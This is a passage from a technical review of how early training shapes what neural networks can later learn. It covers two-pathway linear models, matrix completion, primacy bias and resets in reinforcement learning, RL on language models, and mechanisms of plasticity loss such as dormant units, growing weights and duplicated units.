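Now suppose the block comes late, when both pathways have reached 4.95 and the remaining error is only 0.1. With B blocked, A rises to 5.05 and learning ends. This is true at any depth, and if the error is already zero, the block changes nothing.

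Even without a block, a small difference at the start can lead one pathway to dominate. If A starts at 0.011 and B at 0.010, a network of depth 4 ends with shares of about 8.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues found this kind of accidental specialisation in simulated networks. It became stronger with depth, and the pathway that dominated a given mode varied from one random start to another. The pathways would share every mode equally only in an infinitely wide network, where the random differences vanish. In a deep network, then, an early block mainly determines which pathway dominates, which would otherwise be left to chance.

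### Early, middle and late blocks

Kleinman and colleagues solved the equations numerically for depths from 2 to 13, blocking B for 15 epochs either at the start of training or after epoch 100. The early block shifted learning towards A, and the shift grew with depth. After the late block, neither pathway dominated on average.

They then trained real linear networks with four layers per pathway on the family-tree data at a constant learning rate. A block during the first 150 epochs confined every mode to pathway A. An equally long block starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. A block starting at epoch 400 affected only the four weakest modes. The network had already learned the others, and both pathways kept their shares of them. Networks with nonlinear units behaved similarly, although with ReLU, a common type, the block starting at epoch 400 also slightly shifted modes that were only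 partly learned.

On this account, each mode has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned that mode. If fine detail is one of the weaker patterns and is learned after coarse shapes, this might help explain why blur harmed image classifiers most when it occurred some way into training.

The effect of a late block depends partly on whether the block removes B's existing output. Kleinman and colleagues stopped B's weights from changing but kept its output in the total, so A had to learn only what B had not yet supplied. Covering an eye also removes the signal that the eye was already providing. If B's output were removed after both pathways had reached 5, A would grow to 10 to compensate. Restoring B's output would bring the total to 15, and both pathways would shrink until it returned to 10. At depth 4, the equation gives final shares of about 6.4 for A and 3.6 for B.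 This effect is far milder than that of an early block, but Hubel and Wiesel found no detectable effect at all in the adult cat.

### What the early block changes

In the two-pathway model, the early block permanently changes each pathway's share but not the function the network as a whole computes. The shares add up to 10 whether they are 5 and 5 or 9.99 and 0.013. The split would matter if someone later removed pathway A or cut off its input, but it does not affect ordinary test error.

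The blocked pathway keeps its ability to learn. In another simulation, Kleinman and colleagues blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from representing the second-strongest mode. After the block ended, B learned only that mode. This reproduces a 1972 experiment in which the neuroscientist R. W. Guillery covered one eye of an animal and damaged a small part of the other retina. The covered eye later took over the region that matched the damage. In both cases, the deprived side could still learn what the other side had not, so both count as entrenchment without plasticity loss under the definitions used here.

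Another solvable model shows how an internal imbalance can harm generalisation. Lee and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, and prevented some hidden units from learning for a time. If this lasted long enough, those units stayed inactive even after they were free to learn. When the teacher's labels were noisy, extra active units could help average out the noise, so a network with fewer of them generalised less well. However, if the noise was above a certain level, the inactive units eventually became active. This fits the logic of the two-pathway model, since noisy labels keep the error from vanishing.

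The same researchers also trained some networks to imitate a slightly altered teacher for a million steps, and then the true teacher for four million. These networks levelled off at a higher error than a network trained only on the true teacher for four million steps. Lee and colleagues suggest that the altered teacher left the hidden units only partly specialised, which slowed later learning. In this experiment, the early disruption affected what the network computed, at least within the training time allowed.

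### Larger steps can restore the balance

The growth equations assume infinitely small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that steps of realistic size can give a different outcome. Solutions in which one pathway carries a whole mode lie in a narrower, steeper valley of the loss than solutions in which several pathways share it. Gradient descent can settle in a valley only if the valley's curvature is below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a steeper valley, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

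With perfectly fitted data, the curvature for one mode is

$$\lambda = D\left(K_A^{\,2-2/D} + K_B^{\,2-2/D}\right)$$

For $S = 10$ and $D = 4$, the curvature is about 126 if pathway A carries everything and 89 if the pathways share equally. A learning rate between 0.016 and 0.022 therefore makes the one-sided solution unstable but keeps the equal one stable. At depth 2 the two curvatures are the same, so the effect occurs only with three or more layers.

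In Kim and Lee's simulations, one pathway took over at first, as the small-step theory predicts. Then the loss began to oscillate, and the oscillations moved part of the mode into the other pathway. Intermediate learning rates produced a partial rebalancing. The same thing happened in a three-layer network with tanh units. Their networks started with slightly unequal weights and had no temporary block, but under the equations an imbalance evolves the same way whichever of the two caused it. So depth makes the division of labour permanent only if the learning rate is small enough for the network to settle into it.

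### Filling in a matrix

Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion to test whether early training can also damage a linear network's answers. In a table of 100 viewers' ratings of 100 films, for example, most ratings might be missing, and the task is to predict them from the others. This is possible if the table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all of it. A table of rank 5 has five modes with nonzero strength.

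The network represents the table as a product of $D$ matrices, each 100 by 100, and is trained only on the known entries. Infinitely many tables fit these entries, and nothing forces the network to find one of low rank. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that the strengths of the modes grow according to the same factor as before, $K^{2-2/D}$. If the weights start small, a few modes grow large while the rest stay near zero, so the network tends to find a simple table. This tendency increases with depth. When few entries were known, networks of depth 3 and 4 recovered low-rank tables much more accurately than networks of depth 2.

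Kleinman and colleagues asked what happens when a network has already learned something else, so its weights no longer start small. They trained the network for varying lengths of time on a table of rank 10, then for 30,000 epochs on a different table of rank 5. In the standard set-up, the network saw the same 2,000 of the 10,000 positions in both tables. The learning rate stayed constant throughout.

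At depths 2 and 3, networks that trained long enough on the first table ended with higher error on the missing entries than networks trained only on the second. A depth-3 network that switched tables by about epoch 10,000, when it had learned only some of the first table's modes, still found a low-rank solution. When it switched later, extra modes remained through all 30,000 epochs of the second task, and it predicted the missing entries less well.

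In another version, a long first stage still raised the final error, even though every entry was correct. The network first trained on 1,000 entries of the final table and then on 1,500. With too few entries at first, it had apparently learned a needlessly complicated table, and it did not start over when given the new entries.

Smaller starting weights delayed the harm from the first task but made it greater. The delay makes sense if the harm begins only once the network has learned the unwanted modes, because smaller weights take longer to grow.

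In several conditions, the first task did no harm:

- At depth 1, the first task made no difference. Each weight is then a single entry of the table, so training never changes the missing entries. There was little to damage, because a depth-1 network predicts those entries badly whatever its history.
- At depth 3, a first table of rank 2 or rank 5 did no harm before a second table of rank 5. Only a first table of higher rank did.
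- With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the rank-10 table did no harm either. With 4,000, the network ended with exactly five modes.

Unlike the experiment on blurred images, this one always put the unwanted task at the start of training and varied only its length. It didn't test the effect of spending equally long on that task later. The results therefore show that a network's history can affect its final answer, but not that early experience matters more than later experience of the same length.

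### Does depth make the harm worse?

Kleinman and colleagues concluded that deeper networks suffer more from a bad first task. Shin and Yun (2026) dispute this in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*. They trained networks of depths 2 to 5 on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 table, then on 3,000 entries of the same table. They continued each stage until the loss fell below a set threshold, rather than for a fixed number of epochs. The depth-2 networks suffered most, while the deeper ones did nearly as well as if they had seen all 3,000 entries from the start.

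Shin and Yun point to two differences in method. Kleinman and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of epochs, whether or not the network had finished learning. They also reported error relative to a network trained only on the final task. In the rank-10 to rank-5 experiment, that baseline error was 0.053 at depth 2 and 0.0001 at depth 3. If the relative error is a ratio, the same absolute increase would look 530 times as large at depth 3. A deeper network could then appear far more damaged even if it made better predictions.

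Shin and Yun attribute the advantage of depth to how known entries influence one another. At depth 2, two entries that are not linked through shared rows or columns can train almost independently, so the network has no pressure to fit both with a single pattern. At depth 3 or more, every entry depends on the same middle matrix. Learning one entry changes weights that all the others use, which favours a simple table even when the data are sparse. A deeper network is therefore less likely to learn unnecessary modes in the first place.

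This objection is strong for the experiment in which the network first sees part of the right table, but weaker for the switch from rank 10 to rank 5, which Shin and Yun did not repeat. In that switch, the first table contains ten modes, and a preference for simplicity will not stop a network from learning them if it trains for long enough. It remains unclear whether depth would still worsen the harm if the researchers trained every network to convergence and compared absolute errors.

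### When the later data leave the answer open

Shin and Yun also give an example small enough to follow by hand. Take a two-by-two table of rank 1 with 1s on the diagonal, 0.1 in the top right and 10 in the bottom left. A network of depth 2 first sees only the diagonal. If its two matrices start as equal multiples of the identity matrix, it learns

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

This solution fits the diagonal but has rank 2. The network is then trained on a third entry, 0.1, as well. A rank-1 table with these three entries must have 10 in the remaining corner. But because the network already fits the diagonal, its error is only 0.1, and it can remove this by changing its weights slightly and staying close to its original solution. The error vanishes exponentially fast, and the prediction for the missing corner ends up below zero.

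In both the two-pathway model and matrix completion, error drives learning, so structure that already accounts for the data leaves little error to drive further change. Early structure persists when more than one solution fits the later data. In the pathway model, the data determine the sum of the two shares but not the split, so an old split can survive without affecting the output. In matrix completion, the data determine only the known entries, so old modes can survive and make predictions of the missing entries worse.

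Underdetermination is a matter of degree. A 100-by-100 table of rank 5 has only 975 free numbers, so even 1,500 entries contain a lot of information about it. But the network can also represent tables of much higher rank, many of which fit the same entries. Each additional entry rules some of them out. With 4,000 entries known, 6,000 are still missing, but the old modes cause errors in so many known entries that training removes them. No particular number marks the boundary, since Shin and Yun's depth-2 networks were still impaired with 3,000 entries.

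The same condition could apply to the shop's chatbot. Suppose the new transcripts contain no apologies but also no complaints. Training on them would teach the chatbot not to apologise when someone asks about a product, but it could still give angry customers the old apology, because the transcripts contain no examples of how to answer them.

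## Reinforcement-learning agents that overfit their first experience

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, and its own behaviour determines what data it collects next. If it learns badly at first, it may behave badly, collect poor data and fall further behind. In the experiments described so far, a bad start could not worsen the later data, because researchers chose it. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) borrowed the term "primacy bias" from psychology to describe an agent's tendency to overfit its first experience in a way that damages the rest of its learning.

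### How an agent learns from stored experience

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. For a simulated robot, the state might be the positions of its joints, the action might be a set of forces, and the reward might be its running speed. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

Many agents also train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor $\gamma$, often 0.99. The agent can't wait for all of that reward to arrive, so it trains the critic towards a target that includes the critic's own estimate for the next state:

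$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there.

These agents store their past steps in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. The replay ratio is the number of weight updates per step in the environment. With a high ratio, an agent learns more from each step, which helps when steps are slow or expensive.

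Random sampling from a growing buffer favours old experience, because the oldest steps have been in the buffer longest. Suppose the buffer keeps everything, each batch holds $B$ examples and the replay ratio is $R$. By step $T$, the agent will have trained on step $i$ about

$$R\,B\,\ln(T/i)$$

times. With batches of 256, a ratio of 1 and a million steps, that is about 1,770 times for step 1,000 but only 180 times for step 500,000. Raising the ratio multiplies both numbers equally, but it also means that the network trains more while the buffer is nearly empty. At a ratio of 32, the agent makes about 32,000 updates by step 1,000, all on 1,000 examples or fewer.

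### Heavy training on the first hundred steps

Nikishin and colleagues first tested an extreme case. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots, to make a four-legged robot run. A normal agent made one update per step. A second agent made 100,000 updates on its first 100 data points and then trained normally. The second agent still had not recovered after almost a million new steps. Weight decay did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

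The agent might have failed because it behaved so badly that its later data contained nothing useful. The researchers tested this in a second experiment, without the artificial priming. They trained a SAC agent on the same task at a replay ratio of 9, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights and the same replay ratio. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance.

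Since a fresh network could learn the task from the failing agent's data, the data must have been good enough. The failing agent had the same data and algorithm, so the problem was the state of its network. This is close to plasticity loss as Klein and colleagues define it. The researchers saw a similar failure in an agent that had to swing up and balance a pole. It reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but learned nothing from those successes.

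However, the second experiment does not show that the first experience did the damage. The new agent received the whole buffer at once, while the failing agent had trained on it as it grew, so the harm could have happened at any point. Nikishin and colleagues also did not test whether priming does the same harm later, by making the 100,000 updates on 100 data points halfway through a run. Achille and colleagues did include this kind of control, moving a blur of fixed length to different points in training. The results of Nikishin and colleagues show that too much training on too little data can ruin a network, and an agent has the least data at the start.

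### Resetting the network and keeping the buffer

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues proposed giving the last few layers new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance drops after each reset, but often recovers within a few thousand steps because the network can retrain on everything the agent has collected. When they emptied the buffer as well, performance was much worse.

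In 2022, resets improved scores about as much as a new algorithm would. On Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games that allows agents only a small amount of play, resets raised the score of an agent called SPR from 0.380 to 0.478, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. For SAC, on ten robot-control tasks with a maximum score of about 1,000, resets raised the score from 501 to 656. The scores are all interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. The 95% confidence intervals for SAC overlapped, at 389 to 609 without resets and 549 to 753 with them.

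Each of those figures is the best that the agent achieved across several settings. When Nikishin and colleagues varied only SAC's replay ratio, the effect of resets changed from harmful to very large:

| Replay ratio | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At a replay ratio of 1, meaning one update per environment step, the network has little chance to overfit its first few steps, so a reset mostly throws away useful learning. The risk is greater at a ratio of 32, because the network trains heavily while its buffer is nearly empty. The researchers reset SAC every 200,000 steps, so the first replacement network began with about 200,000 examples and could make many updates per step without overtraining on the first few. A high ratio also lets a new network catch up in fewer steps.

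Several checks ruled out simpler explanations. Resets worked almost as well when they restored the agent's original random weights, so the problem was not just unlucky starting weights. Resetting only the optimiser's running averages made almost no difference. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered SAC's score to 219, and weight decay lowered it to 412.

The number of layers reset also mattered. The researchers reset SAC's small networks entirely, but SPR, which learns from images, did best when they reset only the last of its five layers, and resetting all five harmed performance. SPR's lower layers seem to have learned features worth keeping, whereas blur had damaged the lower layers of image classifiers.

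### When value estimates run away

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment and explained the result differently. Their SAC agent had to spin an object with a simulated finger. It collected 1,000 random steps and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. More priming generally delayed learning more, but many agents eventually recovered.

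During priming, the critic's value estimates rose drastically. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ no true value can exceed 100. The estimates became far too high even for steps the critic had trained on. An overfitted critic should be accurate on those steps and wrong elsewhere, so Hussing and colleagues argue that overfitting is the wrong diagnosis.

They blame the target that the critic trains on. The policy may choose an action $a'$ that is not in the buffer, so no data correct the critic if it overestimates that action. The overestimate then goes into the target and raises the critic's other estimates.

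A simplified critic shows how this can get out of hand. Suppose its earlier layers turn the current state and action into a list of features $\phi$, and the next state and action into $\phi'$. Its last layer has weights $w$, so its two estimates are $w\cdot\phi$ and $w\cdot\phi'$, and its error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,w\cdot\phi' - w\cdot\phi$$

If the critic trains on this one step repeatedly, with its features fixed and the target treated as a constant in each update, $w$ changes at the rate $\delta\phi$. The error therefore changes at the rate

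$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \left(\gamma\,\phi\cdot\phi' - \phi\cdot\phi\right)\delta$$

With a single feature, where $\phi = 1$ and $\phi' = 2$, each increase in the current estimate raises the target by 1.98 times as much, so updating the critic toward the target widens the gap between them. The bracket equals 0.98, and the error grows exponentially.

If we divide each list of features by its length, both lists have length 1, so $\phi\cdot\phi'$ cannot exceed 1. The bracket is then at most $-0.01$, and the error shrinks. Hussing and colleagues applied this normalisation to the critic's features. They reason that it keeps very large numbers out of the earlier layers and leaves the last layer to set the scale of the estimates.

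Normalisation completely stopped the divergence during priming, and the agent began to learn as soon as priming ended. Other interventions also support the explanation. Keeping the policy close to actions in the buffer during priming greatly reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. In a variant of the network, replacing the Adam optimiser with gradient descent with momentum almost eliminated the divergence.

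The benefit carried over to ordinary training. At a replay ratio of 8, normalised agents without resets did about as well as standard agents with resets at a ratio of 32. On a very hard set of tasks with a simulated dog, normalised agents learned well even at a ratio of 1, while standard agents did no better than random even with resets, which cannot help much if an agent has never collected useful data.

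Resets still helped normalised agents at a replay ratio of 32, and this combination gave the best mean and interquartile mean of all. Hussing and colleagues conclude that divergence is a major cause of failure at high replay ratios but probably not the only one. Nikishin and colleagues had reported a run in which values diverged and resets fixed the problem. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the critic overfits its first data or fails to fit it at all.

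### Is early experience special?

Divergence can also happen after the start of training. When Hussing and colleagues used a replay ratio of 32 to train agents to make a simulated human run, values diverged at different times in different training runs. They suggest that the risk depends on how many of the possible states and actions the data cover, not on how much experience the agent has. On this view, early training is risky because the buffer covers so little, and an agent whose later experience was equally narrow could fail in the same way.

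Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity during training. They added random offsets to a critic's outputs, used the results as new targets and gave a copy of the critic a fixed number of updates to fit them. If $L$ is the loss before those updates and $L'$ the loss after them, then

$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{L-L'}{L}$$

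A score of 1 means that the critic removed all of the error, and 0 means that it removed none.

On two difficult robot tasks with noisy observations, plasticity fell most early in training. It also fell after each reset, but less each time. Every replacement network was equally new, while the buffer was larger at each reset. This suggests that narrow data, more than new weights, make a network vulnerable to losing plasticity. But the agent's data may also have improved over time, so buffer size is not the only possible explanation.

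Bordne and Biedenkapp tested whether noise makes primacy bias worse. Random noise should largely average out if an agent learns equally from all its experience, but an agent that overfits its first steps will also overfit their noise. Resets should then help more as noise increases. Across three tasks, they did help more as noise in the agent's observations increased. When the noise was in its actions, resets still helped, but their advantage did not grow.

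The researchers did not test the mechanism directly, and some of their results do not fit a simple account. On the easiest task, observation noise left networks more plastic on average. The worst failures on one of the hard tasks came with enormous value estimates, as Hussing and colleagues' explanation predicts, but agents on the other hard task often failed without their value estimates diverging. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that, in noisy environments, keeping value estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early data.

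Recent work tends to focus on preventing the damage during training. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) replaces resets with normalisation, describing resets as drastic, computationally wasteful and still poorly understood. In the latest version of their survey, Klein and colleagues find that general regularisation methods often work better than methods designed to preserve plasticity. But resets remain competitive. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments, they worked better alone than with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise.

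These results give limited support to the idea that early experience determines what a network can later learn. Overfitting early experience can leave an agent's network unable to use good data, but researchers can prevent much of the damage by changing how the critic learns, or undo it by replacing some of the weights. Other changes that build up over training, such as units that stop responding and weights that keep growing, may also make it harder for agents to learn.

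### Reinforcement learning on language models

Language models are usually trained under different conditions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that developers almost always have the current model generate fresh answers, train on them for a few updates and then discard them. This means that no growing buffer favours old answers, and the equivalent of the replay ratio is low. Some popular algorithms, such as GRPO, also have no critic, so they have no value estimates that could diverge. They instead compare each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same question.

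Researchers can still cause similar damage deliberately, by training heavily on a small amount of early data. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on pairs of better and worse answers to mathematics problems. One copy trained normally, while another first made 200 updates on a single small batch. The second copy's mathematics scores did not recover, even after it trained on the rest of the data. This training method has no critic, so value divergence cannot explain the result. As with the running robot, however, the researchers did not try the same heavy training later, and the remaining data may have been too little to undo the damage.

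Moderate reuse of old answers can help. In *ExGRPO* (2025), replaying a model's earlier successes helped stabilise the training of a weaker model. But when replayed answers made up 75% of the training data, performance was worse than with fresh answers alone.

An experiment similar to Nikishin and colleagues' buffer test showed little sign of primacy bias in ordinary training. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every answer that a 1.7-billion-parameter model generated during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate those answers, both right and wrong, with one update per batch. The copy closely matched the original run's progress, even though it received no rewards.

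They also fed the same batches to another copy in reverse order. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, as it imitated the best answers, from late in the original run. It then fell back to about 57% as the copy moved on to earlier, weaker answers. In a further test, training repeatedly on only the final batch nearly matched the full run's performance. In these tests, the most recent data had by far the most influence. But the original run had been successful, so the experiment does not show whether a failing model's answers would also be good enough to train a fresh copy.

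### Pretraining as a first experience

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, apply the term more broadly, treating all of pretraining as a language model's first experience. They argue that pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can add. In their clearest test, they pretrained a network on images of handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, then rewarded it for naming digits correctly. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

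Nguyen and colleagues then studied language models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. A linear approximation around each model's starting weights closely predicted its final behaviour. The average KL divergence between the approximation's predictions and the model's was between 0.04 and 0.13, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that pretraining keeps models close to where they began.

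The same comparison could also mean that pretraining has not made such models rigid, if supervised fine-tuning can change them so much. Reinforcement learning may just change them gently. Progress on hard problems can also be slow for a simpler reason, which is that a model learns nothing from a question when all its answers are wrong and earn the same reward. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning disproportionately improves a model on problems it could already solve, at the expense of others.

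The choice of training problems also matters. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on either hard or easy mathematics problems, then gave it 128 attempts at each problem in an Olympiad-level test. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 68.8% to 69.9% after training on hard problems and fell to 66.4% after training on easy ones. As training on hard problems continued, the model solved more of the problems that the original model had failed to solve, although it forgot how to solve some easier ones. Pretraining therefore made some skills slower to learn, but the model could still learn them.

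Training just before reinforcement learning can also reduce how much a model gains from it. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a 4-billion-weight model 2 passes through a set of mathematics examples and another copy 32 passes. The second copy scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning, 15.8% against 15.2%, but improved less during it. It had become extremely confident in its choice of each next word. This is a clear loss of plasticity, but it followed prolonged training on a narrow dataset late in the model's training, so it is weak evidence about the effects of first experience.

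### Resets when the knowledge is in the weights

An agent can recover after its weights are reset because its experience is still in the replay buffer, but a language model keeps most of what it has learned in its weights. In *FIRE* (2026), fully resetting a language model between two stages of pretraining did more harm than good, even though the model had already lost some plasticity.

Researchers have therefore tried partial resets. To repair their overtrained model, Liu, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those from before fine-tuning, then returned the units most responsible for its overconfidence to their earlier values. After this repair, reinforcement learning improved the model more. Liu, Wang and colleagues moved their model's weights partway back to their starting values at regular intervals, which let them reuse each batch several times.

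If narrow early data are the problem, mixing in some of the later data from the start should also help. Harwani and Zheng tried this with the language models they trained on code, mathematics or another language before English. During both halves of training, they replaced 30% of the updates with updates on a small sample of the later English text. In models with 1 billion weights, this reduced the harm to English in every combination they tested. However, the models also trained on more English, which could account for part of the improvement.

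## The case that rigidity comes from long training

Training can harm a network by overfitting it to a small buffer. A broader claim is that any sufficiently long training makes a network harder to change, whatever it learned first. Most of the evidence for this comes from continual learning, in which a network trains on a series of tasks without being reset to random weights between them.

In the standard demonstration, Dohare and colleagues turned the ImageNet photographs into a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two randomly chosen categories apart. Standard networks gradually became worse at learning new pairs, until they learned no better than a shallow network. Because the pairs were random, the first few were no worse than the rest, so a bad start cannot explain the decline.

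One proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but also scores each hidden unit by how active it is and how large its weights are. It periodically gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the units, choosing those with the lowest scores. This disrupts the network less than the resets researchers use on reinforcement-learning agents, because the most useful units keep their weights.

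In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) tested whether continual backpropagation could repair a network that was already losing its ability to learn. They trained the network on 5 million examples of a task that kept changing, using ordinary gradient descent for the first half and continual backpropagation for the second. The error rose during the first half and began to fall after the switch. If early experience had fixed what the network could become, such a mild repair should have failed.

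*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method kept networks plastic on three problems but not on a fourth, in which a network had to recognise 5 categories of image, then 10, and so on up to 100.

### Units that stop responding

A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$, then passes $z$ through an activation function. With ReLU, the output is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If training changes a unit's weights so much that $z$ is negative for every example, the unit's output is always 0, and so is the slope of the activation function. That slope is a factor in the gradient for the unit's incoming weights, so gradient descent can't change them. The output stays at 0 unless new data or changes in earlier layers make $z$ positive again.

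A unit can also fail when $z$ is positive for every example, because ReLU then passes $z$ on unchanged and the unit can contribute only a linear term. Klein and colleagues describe how a change of task can cause either fault. While the network unlearns its old answers, the gradients may push a unit's $z$ up, or down, for all examples at once.

Many language models use smoother activation functions, so their units rarely become completely inactive. Researchers instead call a unit dormant if its average activity is a very small fraction of its layer's average.

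### Weights that keep growing

Weights often grow during training, and Klein and colleagues list this growth among the common signs of lost plasticity. In a plain network, large weights can make the gradients large and unstable, because each layer's gradient includes the weights of the layers above it as factors.

Normalisation can have the opposite effect. It rescales a layer's values to a standard size, so in the simplest case, multiplying all the weights before it by a constant $c$ changes nothing. If $L(cw) = L(w)$ for all $w$, differentiating both sides gives

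$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w)$$

Doubling the weights therefore halves the gradient. The weights must also move twice as far to have the same effect, so an ordinary gradient step has only a quarter of the effect it had before. With Adam, which largely cancels changes in the size of the gradient, a step has about half the effect. So as the weights grow, the effective learning rate falls even if the learning rate setting stays the same.

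### Too few directions left to learn in

The activity of a layer with 100 units can vary in up to 100 independent ways, but in far fewer if many of the units rise and fall together. Effective rank measures this variety, and is high when activity spreads evenly over many independent patterns and low when a few dominate. A network with low effective rank may represent quite different inputs in similar ways, which makes it harder to train the network to give different answers for them.

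Prakash and colleagues look instead at the curvature of the loss. In a simplified network whose output depends linearly on its trainable weights, the error on a new task splits into independent components. Gradient descent multiplies each component by a constant factor at every step, so after $K$ steps the fraction left is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^K$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature for that component. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a component with curvature 1 shrinks to about 0.004% of its initial size, while one with curvature 0.01 keeps 90%. A network with almost no curvature in most directions can therefore correct only a few kinds of error before its training budget runs out.

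On the ImageNet pairs, a standard network still had useful curvature in many directions at the start of the 50th task. By the 300th, only a few such directions remained. Accuracy on a new task tended to be higher when more of them were left.

Prakash and colleagues also studied tasks that each shuffle the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way. They proved that shuffling does not change the relevant geometry in an infinitely wide version of their simplified network. Every shuffle should therefore be equally hard for a fresh network. If later shuffles are harder for a trained network, its earlier training must have made them harder.

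Other researchers associate lost plasticity with too much curvature. Both can be true if a few directions become very steep while the rest become flat. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, and at that rate the network barely moves along the flat directions.

### Duplicated units

Even if a network has fallen into a bad state, one might expect new data to pull it out again. Joudaki and colleagues explain why this can fail. One reason is that gradient descent cannot separate two units that have become identical. Take a network with two hidden units:

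$$\hat y = a_1\,\sigma(w_1\cdot x) + a_2\,\sigma(w_2\cdot x)$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the units' incoming weights, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. If $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, the gradients for unit $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \delta\,a_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = \delta\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

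When $w_1 = w_2$ and $a_1 = a_2$, the two units receive identical gradients for every input and every correct answer, so training on a new task cannot separate them. Random batches do not help, because both units are trained on the same batch. From then on, the pair can only compute what one unit could.

Joudaki and colleagues prove a more general version, in which individual weights may differ as long as certain sums over groups of units match. Duplicated units and permanently silent ones together form what they call a trap, a set of weight values that gradient descent never leaves once it enters. Adam cannot escape the duplicates either if its running averages for them also start equal.

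To test this, the researchers trained a small network and then built a wider one by copying its units. The wider network had many more weights, but under ordinary gradient descent it kept behaving like the small one. Adding random noise to the gradients or using dropout made the copied units differ from each other. In simple networks, one step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough for the copies to start diverging. In image transformers, a small disturbance also made the copies diverge, but not by much.

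Only exact duplicates are therefore fully trapped. Units that are very similar but not identical receive slightly different gradients, which may make them less alike or more alike. How long a real network would stay near such a trap depends on the curvature around it, which Joudaki and colleagues leave open.

### The possible cost of compression

Joudaki and colleagues argue that the same process that helps a network generalise also leads it into these traps. Late in training, an image classifier tends to give nearly the same internal description to all photographs in a category, such as cats. This discards irrelevant differences between photographs, which can help the network recognise new ones. But it also leaves the network with about as many independent patterns as there are categories, and a later task may need others.

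The mathematical argument assumes that the values entering the activation functions follow a bell curve. A nonlinear activation function then weakens every correlation between units that is neither zero nor perfect, which raises the effective rank. The rank can settle only when each pair of units is either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated, and perfectly correlated units are duplicates. Activation functions also weaken correlations more when their inputs fall in their flat regions more often. Pressure towards varied features can therefore silence some units, while compression duplicates others.

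The researchers trained four kinds of network on 40 image tasks in a row. As training accuracy fell, silent or duplicated units built up, and the proportion of each depended on the kind of network. This fits the argument but does not show that those units caused the decline. The theorem shows where the rank can settle, but it does not show that training will take it there.

In the matrix-completion experiments, training a three-layer network first on a low-rank table did it no harm, but training it first on a high-rank table did. This is a reason to doubt that compression is always harmful. It probably does harm only when the next task requires something the network has discarded.

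### Why one symptom is not enough

A network can look healthy by these measures and still be unable to learn. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a counterexample. Suppose a network has distinct, equally strong features for 98 of 100 inputs, no features for the other two, and output weights that are all zero. A new task requires it to output 1 for one of those two inputs, −1 for the other and 0 for the remaining 98.

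The network already outputs 0 for everything, so its only errors are on the two inputs whose features are all zero. The gradient for the output weights is zero because those features are zero, and the gradient for the incoming weights is zero because the output weights are zero. The network will therefore never learn the task, even though its effective rank is 98 out of a possible 100.

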